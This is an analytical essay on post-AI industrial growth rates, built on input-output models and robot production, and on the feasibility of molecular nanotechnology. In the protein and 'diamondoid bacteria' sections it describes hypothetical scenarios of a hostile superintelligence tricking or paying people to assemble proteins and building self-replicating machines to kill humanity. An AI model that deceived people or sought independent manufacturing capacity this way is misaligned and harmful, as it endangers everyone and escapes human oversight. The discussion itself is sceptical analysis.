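Davidson and Hadshar expect this expansion to start later than the intelligence explosion and to be slower at first. Cognitive work leaves documents and recordings that AI can learn from, whereas data on physical work is expensive to collect. A company that has trained a model can immediately run millions of copies, but building a million robots would take years even with a perfect humanoid design. Robot technology also improves more slowly, doubling in efficiency every one to four years by their guess, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms.

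### Learning curves and faster doublings

If robots became half as expensive to make, the same robot workforce could make twice as many in a year, and the growth rate would double. To estimate how soon that might happen, Davidson and Hadshar use learning curves based on Wright's law, which relates costs to the total amount ever produced. Across the economy, that total has to double about three times before costs halve. The figure is 1 to 2.5 doublings for computer hardware and 2 to 10 for energy technologies. It is only a fifth of a doubling for Moore's law, which they treat as an outlier. They expect one to five doublings for robots.

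The table shows what this would mean if the first doubling took a year and the growth rate rose only when costs had halved.

| Doublings needed to halve costs | Time for the tenth doubling | Years to grow 1,024-fold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Costs never fall | 1 year | 10 |
| 5 | 6 months | 7.5 |
| 3 | 6 to 7 weeks | 5.4 |
| 1 | 17 hours | 2 |

Falling costs make the growth hyperbolic, so some limit must eventually stop it. Davidson and Hadshar look to animals for a plausible top speed. Fruit fly populations can double within days in ideal conditions, and rat populations in about six weeks. However, rats grow by eating material that other organisms have already assembled, while an industry has to mine and refine its own.

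They also ask whether the Earth would run out of room for robots before doublings became that fast. By their count, companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025. If each robot used 100 watts, about as much as a human body, 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10^14 of them. That would allow a billionfold increase. If costs halved with every three doublings, the doubling time would fall to a few hours.

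This calculation is too generous because it starts from the tiny number of humanoid robots. The world already uses about 20 trillion watts of power, so using 5% of sunlight would increase energy use only 500-fold, or nine doublings. Under the same rule, the energy industry's doubling time would fall only eightfold, from a year to six or seven weeks. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that equipment with a less favourable learning curve could slow the growth of everything else.

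*The Industrial Explosion* argues that raw materials are unlikely to limit growth, because resource shortages have never capped economic growth before. One reader reasonably objected that humanity spent most of its history at the Malthusian limit, where a shortage of land kept growth down. Modern economies have found substitutes for scarce materials, but they were growing by only a few per cent a year, so their record is weak evidence about an economy that doubles every year.

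### Calculating how fast an economy can copy itself

Binder's more careful method begins with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to predict America's steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy described this way can grow if it reinvests all its output. This is now called the von Neumann growth rate.

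A toy example is an economy with a steelworks, a machine shop and one kind of machine, which can work in either. A machine can make 4 tonnes of steel a year in the steelworks, or 2 new machines a year in the machine shop, using 2 tonnes of steel for each. One machine in ten wears out every year.

If the economy has 100 machines and divides them equally between the steelworks and the machine shop, the steelworks makes 200 tonnes a year, exactly enough for the machine shop to make 100 machines. Ten of those replace worn-out machines and the other 90 are extra, so the economy grows at a rate of 0.9 a year. Because new machines go to work immediately, the economy doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.9 years, or about nine months. No other split makes it grow faster. With 60 machines in the steelworks, some of the steel goes unused, and with 40 the machine shop runs short of steel.

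*The AI Industrial Explosion* does the same calculation for the 398 industries in the American tables for 2017:

1. For each industry, find the goods it uses up to make a dollar's worth of output. A carmaker uses up steel and electricity, for example.
2. Add the buildings and equipment it needs, and how quickly they wear out.
3. Replace its workers with robots and rented computing power, and add two industries to supply them.
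4. Set household consumption to zero and find the mix of industries that lets all of them grow together at the fastest rate.

In symbols, this means finding the largest growth rate g that satisfies

x = Ux + Wx + gKx

Here x is the list of every industry's yearly output. For each dollar of output, U is the goods used up, W is the replacements for worn-out equipment, and K is the stock of buildings and equipment required. Total output must exactly cover all three needs.

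The doubling time depends on how many hours the equipment runs. At present working hours, the economy doubles in 1.2 years. In Binder's "emergency" case, every plant runs around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation, with realistic stops for maintenance. The economy then grows at a rate of 0.788 a year and doubles in about ten and a half months. If machines never stopped, it would double in under seven months. The table starts from the emergency case with free labour and adds one complication at a time.

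| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Mining and fuel need twice as much equipment | 0.70 | 12 months |
| New equipment and buildings take time to enter use | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

### What slows the calculation down

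At $30,000 each, robots add little to the doubling time, because a growing economy spends far more on buildings and other machinery. But if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the emergency case rises from 10.5 months to 18. That is a larger effect than Binder suggests when he writes that a tenfold increase would not significantly affect the growth rate.

Ore gets poorer as miners use up the best deposits. Copper ore contained about 2% copper on average in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. *The AI Industrial Explosion* projects that miners in an economy five times as large would dig ore with only 0.25% copper, which would take about twice as much equipment per tonne of metal. Iron, which heavy industry needs most, would be almost as easy to mine as it is now. Over the first several doublings, poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about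 0.02.

Copper might become a serious problem after roughly tenfold growth. Below a concentration of about 0.1%, the metal is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could switch most wiring to aluminium, which is much more abundant, but motors and transformers would be bulkier.

Oil would run short sooner. Producers have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and building an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. Coal could last much longer, but burning it would do terrible damage to the climate. If the economy ran entirely on electricity, at the costs projected for 2030, it would double in about 17 months with nuclear power and 18 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. The solar figure is probably too optimistic, because four hours of storage wouldn't keep a factory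 running all night.

Construction delays matter more in an economy that grows quickly, because a half-finished factory ties up materials that could be producing something. If new machines in the toy economy took six months to start working, its growth rate would fall from 0.9 to 0.63, and it would double in 13 months instead of nine. Binder's table assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six for buildings. Since materials arrive throughout construction, a six-month average wait corresponds to about a year of building. The best current projects are faster than that, such as Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took 168 days. Even with an average wait of two years for buildings, the economy would double in about 17 months if equipment started working immediately and mining costs didn't rise.

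Consumption makes the largest difference in the table. In Binder's simpler estimate, an economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months, as would the goods and services going to people. The table's 26 months is more cautious because it also includes delays and costlier mining. Binder expects competition to push reinvestment above half, since a country that consumed less would soon have a much larger industry than its rivals.

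### Getting there from today's economy

These growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. In the toy economy, suppose 80 of the 100 machines started in the steelworks. The machine shop could make only 40 machines a year, so the economy would grow at 0.3 instead of 0.9 until it had corrected the imbalance. The American economy is much further from its fastest-growing mix. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of its output to about 17%, and metals from 0.6% to nearly 7%.

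The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this change using 71 broader industries. A planner decides what to build but cannot reduce anyone's present consumption. Binder measures the economy's size by the output of its utilities, because everything needs energy and the number of power stations grows slowly. Machinery and metal production double within months. In the emergency case, utility output takes 2.4 years to double, even if new plants start work immediately. The second doubling takes another 1.4 years and the third takes 1.1.

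The next table adds construction delays and limits on reinvestment, and shows how many years the first doubling of utilities takes.

| Maximum share of output reinvested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Reinvesting more than about 70% doesn't help, because the industries that make machines and buildings can't expand any faster. Demolishing offices and shops for their materials saves a few months at most, because people still use most of these buildings and little in them would be useful in a factory.

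The size of the initial investment matters surprisingly little. In a simpler version of the model, investors use part of national output to start a separate robot economy, which then reinvests everything it makes. Total production doubles in about five years if they invest 13% of output each year, and in about twelve if they invest only 0.1%. The smaller robot economy starts out 130 times smaller, but it can make up that difference in about seven doublings, which take about a year each.

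The assumption that a planner knows exactly which industries to expand is optimistic. Real investors might wait to see whether the robots worked, and the first automated building sites would probably be slow. But companies will probably have automated a good deal before AI can do everything, in which case the transition would start from a better position than today's economy. Binder doesn't estimate either effect.

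### Factories that don't need to last

Binder considers the one-year doubling time conservative because present production methods suit human workers earning human wages. He later calculated the growth rate if the methods changed but the technology stayed at a level industry has already reached. His central range is 1 to 2 per year, a doubling time of four to eight months if all output is reinvested.

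The simplest change is to stop building things that only human workers need, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. With the fastest construction times achieved today, this change alone brings the growth rate to 0.88, even after allowing for delays. Binder is most confident about this change.

Another way to speed up growth is to build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Suppose a machine costs $100 and loses 10% of its value each year, while a flimsier one that does the same work costs $80 and loses 20%. At 5% interest, the durable machine costs $15 a year in interest and wear and the flimsy one costs $20, so a company today buys the durable one. In an economy growing at 90% a year, the money spent on a machine could have earned 90% elsewhere, so the durable machine costs $100 a year and the flimsy one $88. If the economy doubles every year, there is little reason to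 build a factory to last 30 years, because by then there would be about a billion times as many factories.

Older production methods could help for a similar reason. Since 1947, the von Neumann growth rate of American industry has fallen by more than half. Companies replaced expensive workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also increased the equipment needed for each unit of output. If robot labour were cheap, some of the abandoned methods would become the better choice again. When Binder made methods from five different years between 1947 and 2017 available in the model, alongside the other changes, the growth rate reached 1.7 to 1.8.

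The range of four to eight months is much less certain than the one-year figure. Binder had the AI model Claude estimate how much engineers could cut the cost of each kind of equipment, and no measurements support those estimates. A 1947 steel mill also made a narrower range of steels than a modern one, and comparing tonnes doesn't fully capture that difference. Making factories cheaper hardly speeds up growth once the doubling time is close to the time it takes to build one.

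### What the tables can't show

Each industry in the tables is an average of many products, so the tables could hide an essential component that was especially hard to multiply by grouping it with easier ones. Binder, writing online as djbinder, accepted that they might hide a shortage of advanced chips, though he doubted it. His figures also depend on Carlsmith's very uncertain estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain.

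The results don't seem to depend much on using American data. With free labour and present working hours, a less detailed version of the calculation gives doubling times of 1.8 years for Germany, 1.4 for Japan, 1.3 for the United States and 1.0 for France. The comparison leaves out China, the world's largest manufacturer.

The calculation also assumes that robots do all the mining, building, manufacturing and energy production, including repairs, though not services such as medicine or childcare. A post sharing Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right. The tables show that if robots could do this work cheaply, shortages of metal and slow construction wouldn't keep growth near today's few per cent a year. They don't cover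 when robots will be able to do it, or whether governments and investors would choose to expand industry so quickly.

Even so, the result helps narrow the disagreement. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that economists who expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. Someone could accept full automation and still expect politics or weak demand to keep growth slow, but they would need to explain why those obstacles would hold everywhere.

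### Robots in 2026

The robots needed to start this process don't exist yet. Binder reports that current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Those are advances in handling objects, but a self-copying industry would also need robots that could repair a jammed rolling mill or rewire a substation in places they had never seen.

Binder argues that the machinery is already good enough and only the control is missing. People began handling radioactive material with remote-controlled arms in the late 1940s, and have since used similar machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. This shows that a machine under skilled control can do difficult physical work. It is weaker evidence that the work would be cheap, because people mostly used these machines in places they couldn't safely or easily reach, where they could tolerate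 high costs and slow progress.

Prices are falling towards the level Binder assumes, at least for small robots. The Chinese company Unitree charges about $13,500 for the G1, a child-sized humanoid, and Tesla reportedly hopes to bring the price of its adult-sized Optimus down to $20,000. But we can't infer from either price what a robot would cost if it could do a factory worker's job around the clock for years.

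The research firm Omdia estimated that companies still shipped only about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Factories have far more robots of other kinds, mostly fixed arms that repeat programmed movements. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million in 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate, the total would double in eight years.

In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the number of robots passes 20 million about four years after full automation. As a check, Binder cites an estimate by Epoch AI that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 million to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand rose very sharply. To reach that level from 13,000 in 2025, they would have to double production every six or seven months for five years. Davidson and Hadshar note that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years.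 Humanoid production could grow faster than that at first because it starts so small, but it would have to keep up the pace even after output reached the millions.

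## What would nanotechnology add, and could it be built?

In Binder's most optimistic estimate, factories double in about four months, and they can't double much faster because they take time to build. Machines the size of a bacterium might escape this limit, since bacteria can copy themselves in under an hour. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed such machines in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book for general readers, and analysed them in much more detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). He called the idea nanotechnology. When scientists began to use that word for almost any work on very small things, he renamed it molecular manufacturing.

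A superintelligence might want molecular manufacturing for independence as well as speed. If it could grow computers and solar collectors from common chemicals, it wouldn't have to wait for ASML's chipmaking machines or a grid connection. The technology therefore plays a large part in the fastest takeoff scenarios.

### How a molecular factory would work

Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random, choosing the ingredients and conditions so that most reactions give the right product. Drexler proposed fixing a reactive molecule to the end of a tiny arm and pressing it against a chosen spot on the workpiece, where it would bond. A computer would then move the arm to the next spot. This is positional assembly, or mechanosynthesis when mechanical force drives the reaction.

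The arm has to hold its molecule steady even though heat makes everything at this scale shake. A part with stiffness k at temperature T typically moves by

displacement = √(k_B × T ÷ k)

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Drexler, in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, considers a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre achievable. At room temperature, a part that stiff moves by about 0.014 nanometres, roughly a tenth of the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. It would have to stray about ten times as far to bond in the wrong place. Drexler suggests an error rate of around one in 10^15 operations.

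A cube of diamond a thousandth of a millimetre wide contains about 1.8 × 10^11 atoms. If each operation placed one atom and one operation in 10^15 went wrong, about one cube in 5,700 would contain a mistake. If one operation in a billion went wrong, the average cube would contain nearly 180 mistakes.

Drexler's designs use diamond and similar materials because the structures need to be stiff. Stiff structures are also easier to simulate than floppy ones such as proteins, so engineers can be more confident about designs that use them. But engineers have no way to build these designs yet, and Drexler accepts that stiff structures are among the hardest to make with present chemistry.

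Small machines work quickly because their moving parts don't have far to travel. If an arm shrinks to half its length and moves at the same speed, each movement takes half as long. The arm and the components it handles both weigh an eighth as much, so it processes twice as much material for its weight in the same time. By this rule, machines a millionth the length are a million times as productive per kilogram.

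Even at a million atoms a second, a single tiny arm would need more than a billion years to make a gram of anything, according to *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*. *Nanosystems* instead describes a desktop factory with vast numbers of arms, which would join small blocks into larger ones in ten stages. The factory would weigh about a kilogram and turn simple organic molecules into about a kilogram of products an hour (Freitas and Merkle, 2004, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*).

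*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also gives a simpler example of how the stages fit together. A machine a metre wide takes 100 seconds to join eight half-metre blocks. A half-metre machine makes each block in 50 seconds, so four of them can keep the large one supplied. Together these four weigh half as much as the large machine, and the next stage down weighs half as much as they do. It takes about 30 stages to get from a metre to a nanometre, but because each stage is twice as fast as the one it feeds, a product passes through all of them in under 200 seconds.

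The largest machines therefore limit the factory's speed. Drexler expects the whole factory to produce about as much for its weight as the final assembly line of an ordinary factory, so the millionfold gain applies only to its smallest parts. This would still be a very large improvement, because the factory would start from raw chemicals, while an ordinary assembly line depends on mines, refineries and thousands of suppliers.

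If the desktop factory could make all its own parts, it could copy itself in about an hour, but that condition is hard to meet. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that a chip factory can't make another chip factory, because it is made of steel, glass and concrete and can produce only chips. A molecular factory would have to be made entirely of materials that it could handle itself.

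### Forty doublings

*Engines of Creation* calculates how fast a single free-floating machine could multiply. Drexler's replicator contains a billion atoms and places a million a second, so it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. After ten hours there would be 68 billion replicators. They would weigh a ton in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two, although he adds that they would run out of chemicals long before then.

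Turning one gram of any self-copying machinery into a million tonnes takes about 40 doublings, because a million tonnes is a trillion grams and 2^40 is about a trillion. This takes 40 hours if the doubling time is an hour, 40 days if it is a day and 40 years if it is a year, as long as materials and energy don't run short. The table compares Drexler's machines with living things in ideal conditions.

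| What is doubling | Doubling time | Time for 40 doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drexler's 1986 replicator | 17 minutes | 11 hours |
| *E. coli* bacteria | 20 minutes | 13 hours |
| The *Nanosystems* factory | 1 hour | 40 hours |
| Fast-growing single-celled algae | About 3 hours | 5 days |
| The fastest duckweed | About 30 hours | 50 days |
| Fruit flies | About 3 days | 4 months |
| Rats | 6 weeks | 4.6 years |
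| A robot economy using present methods | About 1 year | 40 years |

The last row makes robots look a little worse than it should, because they wouldn't have to start from a gram. The world's steelmakers already produce a million tonnes of steel about every five hours. Molecular manufacturing would start from almost nothing, but if it doubled every hour, it would catch up within days.

Drexler's early replicators also led to fears of "grey goo", tiny machines that multiply out of control and consume everything around them. In 2004 he said that molecular manufacturing didn't need self-replicating machines of that kind. The arms in a desktop factory would be bolted in place and useless outside it. This design makes accidents less likely but doesn't slow growth, because a factory that builds a second factory on command has the same doubling time as one that does it unprompted.

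### What living things prove

Bacteria show that physics allows machines made of common elements to copy themselves in minutes. Algae and duckweed, a tiny floating plant, are a better comparison for an industry because they need only sunlight, air, water and dissolved minerals.

Smaller organisms tend to reproduce faster. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that this is partly because they have more surface for their volume, so they can absorb material more quickly. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the time an organism takes to reproduce rises with the fourth root of its mass. A rat weighs about 3 × 10^14 times as much as a bacterium, so it should take about 4,200 times as long to reproduce. If the bacterium takes 20 minutes, the rat should take about eight weeks, which is close to the actual six. Because the rule works over such a wide range of sizes, it suggests that a tiny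 replicator could copy itself much faster than a humanoid robot could.

However, no organism can make a computer chip or a jet engine. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that small replicators could multiply first and then build larger machines, guided by something like a biological instinct or by an AI system. But a machine that can make many different things needs more parts than a bacterium, and it has to copy all of them.

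Living things also cast some doubt on the speed Drexler assumed. He justified a million atoms a second by citing enzymes such as carbonic anhydrase, which processes almost a million molecules a second, but that enzyme repeats one simple reaction. The ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, is more like an assembler because it follows instructions and chooses among 20 kinds of building block. In bacteria it adds about 20 blocks a second, or roughly 300 atoms. A single arm working at that speed would take more than five weeks to copy Drexler's replicator. Bacteria still reproduce quickly because each one contains tens of thousands of ribosomes. An artificial replicator could use many arms too, but each extra arm would also have to be copied.

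Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls the comparison with fruit flies weak evidence on its own, partly because anyone who dislikes the answer can choose a different organism. In the table, 40 doublings take anywhere from 13 hours to nearly five years, depending on the organism. The comparison is much better evidence that fast copying is possible than of how fast an industry would grow.

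### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, thought Drexler's machines were impossible. In his 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he asked how soon we would see them and wrote, "The simple answer is never."

A chemical reaction may involve a dozen atoms in a space a nanometre wide. Smalley argued that a machine would need a separate finger to control each atom, and that the fingers would be too fat to fit because they are also made of atoms. They would also be sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

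Drexler replied in an open letter, which led to the exchange printed in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. He said he had never proposed such fingers. When two molecules react, most of their atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, so a machine needs to position only the molecules, as ribosomes routinely do without fingers.

Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but said they work only in water. He argued that a water-based machine couldn't make anything that water destroys, and that biology has never produced a silicon crystal, steel or aluminium. He asked Drexler what chemistry, if any, he had in mind that would be as precise as that of enzymes but work without water.

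Richard Smalley was partly wrong to say that enzymes need water. In the 1980s Alexander Klibanov, a chemist at MIT, showed that some enzymes keep working in almost dry organic solvents. But this hardly helps Drexler's case, because enzymes in a solvent still can't make steel.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would control which molecules meet, preventing most unwanted reactions. Groups of atoms next to the reaction site could imitate the effects of a solvent or a catalyst. Chemists already make diamond and semiconductors without water by letting hot gases react on a surface, and he proposed adding control over where each reaction happens.

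In his last letter, Smalley argued that if a robot arm pushed two molecules together, they would react, but mostly in the wrong way. He compared this to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love just by pushing them together. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

This objection is much stronger than the one about fingers. Ribosomes show that precise construction doesn't require a finger for every atom, but a machine might be unable to make its own parts if only a few reactions work. Freitas and Merkle later argued that a short list of reactions could be enough. In 2008 they used simulations to propose nine tools that could together build diamond structures and more tools of the same kind.

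*Engines of Creation* uses Leonardo da Vinci's machines as an example that helps explain this dispute. His gears and chain drives worked when people finally built them, in some cases centuries later, but his flying machines could never have worked because nobody in his time understood aerodynamics. Drexler thought molecular machines were like the gears, since physicists already know the laws that govern atoms and bonds. Smalley thought chemistry still had surprises that would ruin the designs, as aerodynamics ruined Leonardo's flying machines.

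Later reviewers mostly found the idea possible but unproven. Drexler told Open Philanthropy (2014), now Coefficient Giving, that an official 2006 US assessment had found no fundamental problem with his analysis but had said that analysis alone couldn't settle the matter. The scientist Adam Marblestone told Open Philanthropy that the idea seemed compatible with known physics, although many of Drexler's specific proposals might be wrong. The economist Robin Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler*, judged that little in *Nanosystems* was "likely to be very wrong". Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) reported that there was still little consensus about whether the technology was feasible, how to develop it or when it might arrive.

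### Starting with proteins

Drexler's 2003 letter also suggested how to begin without stiff tools. Molecules that assemble themselves in water would form crude machines, which would help build machines with better control, until the machines no longer needed water.

In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky described an AI system taking a similar route. The system works out which proteins it needs, orders them by email, and pays someone to mix the vials or tricks them into doing it. The proteins assemble into a simple machine that accepts instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker. This machine builds a better one, and so on. He imagined that the whole process might take about a week from the time the system solved protein folding, which means working out a protein's shape from its sequence.

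Scientists can now do the early steps. In 2024 AlphaFold 3 extended AlphaFold 2's predictions to proteins bound to DNA and to small molecules such as drugs. Both mostly predict a protein's shape at rest. Predicting how a protein moves, which matters a great deal for a machine, is still much harder.

Researchers have also become good at designing new proteins. David Baker of the University of Washington shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Another group published a design tool called BindCraft in 2025, and an average of 46% of its tested designs stuck to their intended target. Earlier methods often required thousands of attempts.

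A protein that sticks to something is far simpler than one that builds something. In 2022 Baker's laboratory designed protein axles and rings that fit together and turn, but they have no motor, so only random thermal motion moves them. In 2025 the laboratory reported enzymes designed from scratch that carry out a reaction with several steps, though much less efficiently than the best natural enzymes.

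Also in 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs and 16 worked, which shows that biologists still rely heavily on trial and error. The viruses copy themselves only inside a bacterium, which supplies the ribosomes and nearly everything else.

The materials are easy to order. Companies deliver custom DNA within days or weeks. Many check orders against lists of dangerous sequences, but the sequences for an entirely new machine might not resemble any on those lists.

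Nobody has done the later steps. No designed protein machine follows a stream of instructions to build things, and none has built a working machine from stiffer materials. Protein folding has been largely solved for years without leading to molecular manufacturing, so it wasn't the main obstacle for human scientists. A superintelligence might get through the remaining steps much faster, but Yudkowsky's one-week timeline is possible only if they need almost no trial and error.

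### Moving atoms and building molecular machines

Experiments in moving individual atoms began with the scanning tunnelling microscope, which passes a sharp metal tip over a surface and measures a tiny electric current between them. In 1989 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer used one to drag 35 xenon atoms across a very cold metal surface and spell out "IBM". The atoms rested loosely on the surface, so the physicists didn't have to make or break any strong bonds.

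Ten years later, Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho at Cornell picked up a single carbon monoxide molecule with such a tip and bonded it to a single iron atom. In 2003 a team in Japan removed chosen silicon atoms from a silicon surface, and put atoms back, using only mechanical force. In 2016 a group in Delft made a larger structure that stored a kilobyte of data in the arrangement of missing chlorine atoms on a copper surface. A computer did most of the moving, and the structure was flat, like the earlier ones.

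Chemists have made molecular machines that work in liquids, and three chemists shared the 2016 Nobel Prize for this work. In 2013 a team at the University of Manchester made the closest thing yet to an artificial ribosome, a ring that slides along a molecular thread, collects amino acids and joins them in order. It joined three amino acids, taking about 12 hours for each, while a natural ribosome can add nearly a million in 12 hours. The same group later made a molecular arm, driven by changes in acidity, that picks up another molecule, swings it to a new position and releases it.

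Drexler's designs require the much harder task of placing atoms one after another, in three dimensions, on a stiff structure with strong bonds. In the early 2000s Freitas and Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration to do this with diamond. They expected programmable assembly working in parallel by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030.

### The argument over "diamondoid bacteria"

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes online as titotal reviewed what had become of that project. Yudkowsky had given "diamondoid bacteria" as an example of what a hostile superintelligence might build. They would replicate using sunlight and elements from the air, spread through the atmosphere, enter people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. Titotal found that Yudkowsky had apparently invented the phrase in 2021, and that the nearest real research was the work on diamond mechanosynthesis.

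Almost all of that work was simulation. In one paper, a tool holds a pair of carbon atoms against a diamond surface. The pair bonds to both the tool and the diamond, and the tool then pulls away. Titotal compares this to a bricklayer who glues a brick to his hand and to the wall, then rips his hand free. In the simulations, a tool with germanium atoms at its tip took the carbon away with it four times out of five, and the silicon version did so every time. A later paper reported that the germanium tool worked reliably, which titotal found hard to believe. If two loaded tools touched, they would fuse together.

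Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the project's only experimental team. He told titotal that the team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurry images. When a microscope tip loses its shape on silicon, researchers can usually repair it by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it and move it back. They later switched to silicon, where they flipped atoms between two positions.

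Titotal concluded that the technology was at least 60 years away at the current pace, if it was possible at all. Supporters had a poor forecasting record. In 1999, Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010.

The experiments have since advanced considerably. CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company, belongs to the Canadian Bank Note Company, which bought a small nanotechnology firm in 2017, according to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. CBN Nano's researchers first made the tools. *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) describes them as molecules that stand on a silicon surface and, once activated, hold out a single carbon atom with two hydrogen atoms attached.

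In December 2025 the company described a new way to use a scanning tunnelling microscope. The tip is normally the tool, and researchers often don't know exactly how the atoms at its end are arranged. The CBN team instead put tools of known shape on the flat surface and the workpiece on the probe. The tools can both image the workpiece and react with it, which avoids some of the trouble Moriarty's team had with tips.

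In May 2026 the team reported placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon. A month later, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, including Freitas and Merkle, 2026) described reactions that add atoms and others that remove them. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an overview of the series, says that the team also bonded carbon atoms together by repeating such operations, but that the experiments don't amount to a molecular assembler.

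These results make part of titotal's review out of date, which had described placing even one pair of carbon atoms as too hard. They also weaken Smalley's case, because a positioned tool made the intended bonds without water or an enzyme. They are much weaker evidence about how many reactions work reliably. The team also worked on silicon, so diamond may still be as difficult as Moriarty found it.

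Speed is another problem. At one atom a second, a single arm would need 32 years to build Drexler's billion-atom replicator. Some of the delay in today's experiments comes from manual work, part of which AI can take over. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that moves individual molecules into place.

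Titotal's readers mostly objected to the 60-year figure. One accepted that human scientists wouldn't build a nanofactory soon, but thought the important question was whether a million superintelligences could build one within a few years. This reader guessed there was about a 50% chance of some very powerful nanofactory-like technology, but only about a 5% chance that it would use diamond-like materials, since there are so many others to choose from. The reader also pointed out that someone in 1600 would have thought aeroplanes impossibly far off, because research was so much slower then.

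Titotal agreed that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria was very probably possible in some material, but didn't know how much more impressive. Titotal argued that even a million superintelligences would need laboratories, that building enough laboratories could take more than a year, and that the work would go at a human pace if it relied on human staff. The reader replied that people could act as hands for the AI systems, which would be much faster than ordinary research. Titotal also doubted that starting with proteins would help, since a wobbly protein arm seems no better at placing atoms than a computer-controlled probe.

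Yudkowsky replied that he had mostly stopped saying "diamondoid" and now spoke of "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the old word made people worry that there is no known way to build diamond. Titotal objected that ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds, the strong bonds in which atoms share electrons. Yudkowsky presumably meant machines that use covalent bonds in places where cells rely on weaker forces. Those bonds would make the machines tougher, but weak forces are useful to a machine that has to pick things up and let them go.

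Another reader noted that a machine made of softer materials instead of stiff ones would work more like a cell, with molecules drifting into place, steps that sometimes fail, and a large apparatus for repairs. It might be easier to start building, but Drexler's estimates of speed and accuracy wouldn't apply to it.

### How long would development take?

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, expects a large population of superhuman AI agents to invent new technologies far faster than people could. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, she writes that "a year or two into this process" the agents would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light.

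Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated AI research. But it argues that to conclude nanotechnology would follow in a year or two, we also need to know how hard it is to develop, which almost nobody has tried to estimate. Epoch AI proposes that researchers choose a specific technology, state exactly what the AI systems can do and how many there are, and estimate how long they would take to develop it. The only public example it could think of was Binder's work on how fast robots could expand solar power.

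As evidence that people can make useful estimates about technology that doesn't exist yet, Epoch AI points to examples such as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. It admits that it picked its examples because they were successes. They show that someone can prove a technology possible long before it exists, which is roughly what Drexler tried to do, but they don't show that anyone can predict how long it will take to build.

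Epoch AI also suggests that people who think a superintelligence is too strange to model first consider a billion AI systems as good as the best human experts. If those systems could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the human-level systems would probably fail, people can then discuss what extra ability would make the difference.

*Engines of Creation* predicts that engineers will design and simulate advanced machines before anyone can build them, so years of design work could suddenly become hardware once the first assembler works. A superintelligence could do far more of this work in advance. But simulations of chemical reactions rely on approximations, and the disagreement over the germanium tool shows how much two simulations can differ on a single step.

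The number of experiments that must be done in sequence may therefore matter more than the amount of thinking. Suppose development takes 200 rounds of design and testing, each depending on the last. If a round takes three months, the programme takes 50 years. At two weeks a round, which is fast for protein design today, it takes nearly eight years, and at two days it takes 13 months. If AI systems also chose their experiments 2.3 times as efficiently, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in AI research, the eight years would fall to a little over three.

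The figure of 200 rounds is only an illustration. At two weeks each, 20 rounds would take nine months and 2,000 would take 77 years, and nobody has a good estimate of which number is closer to the truth.

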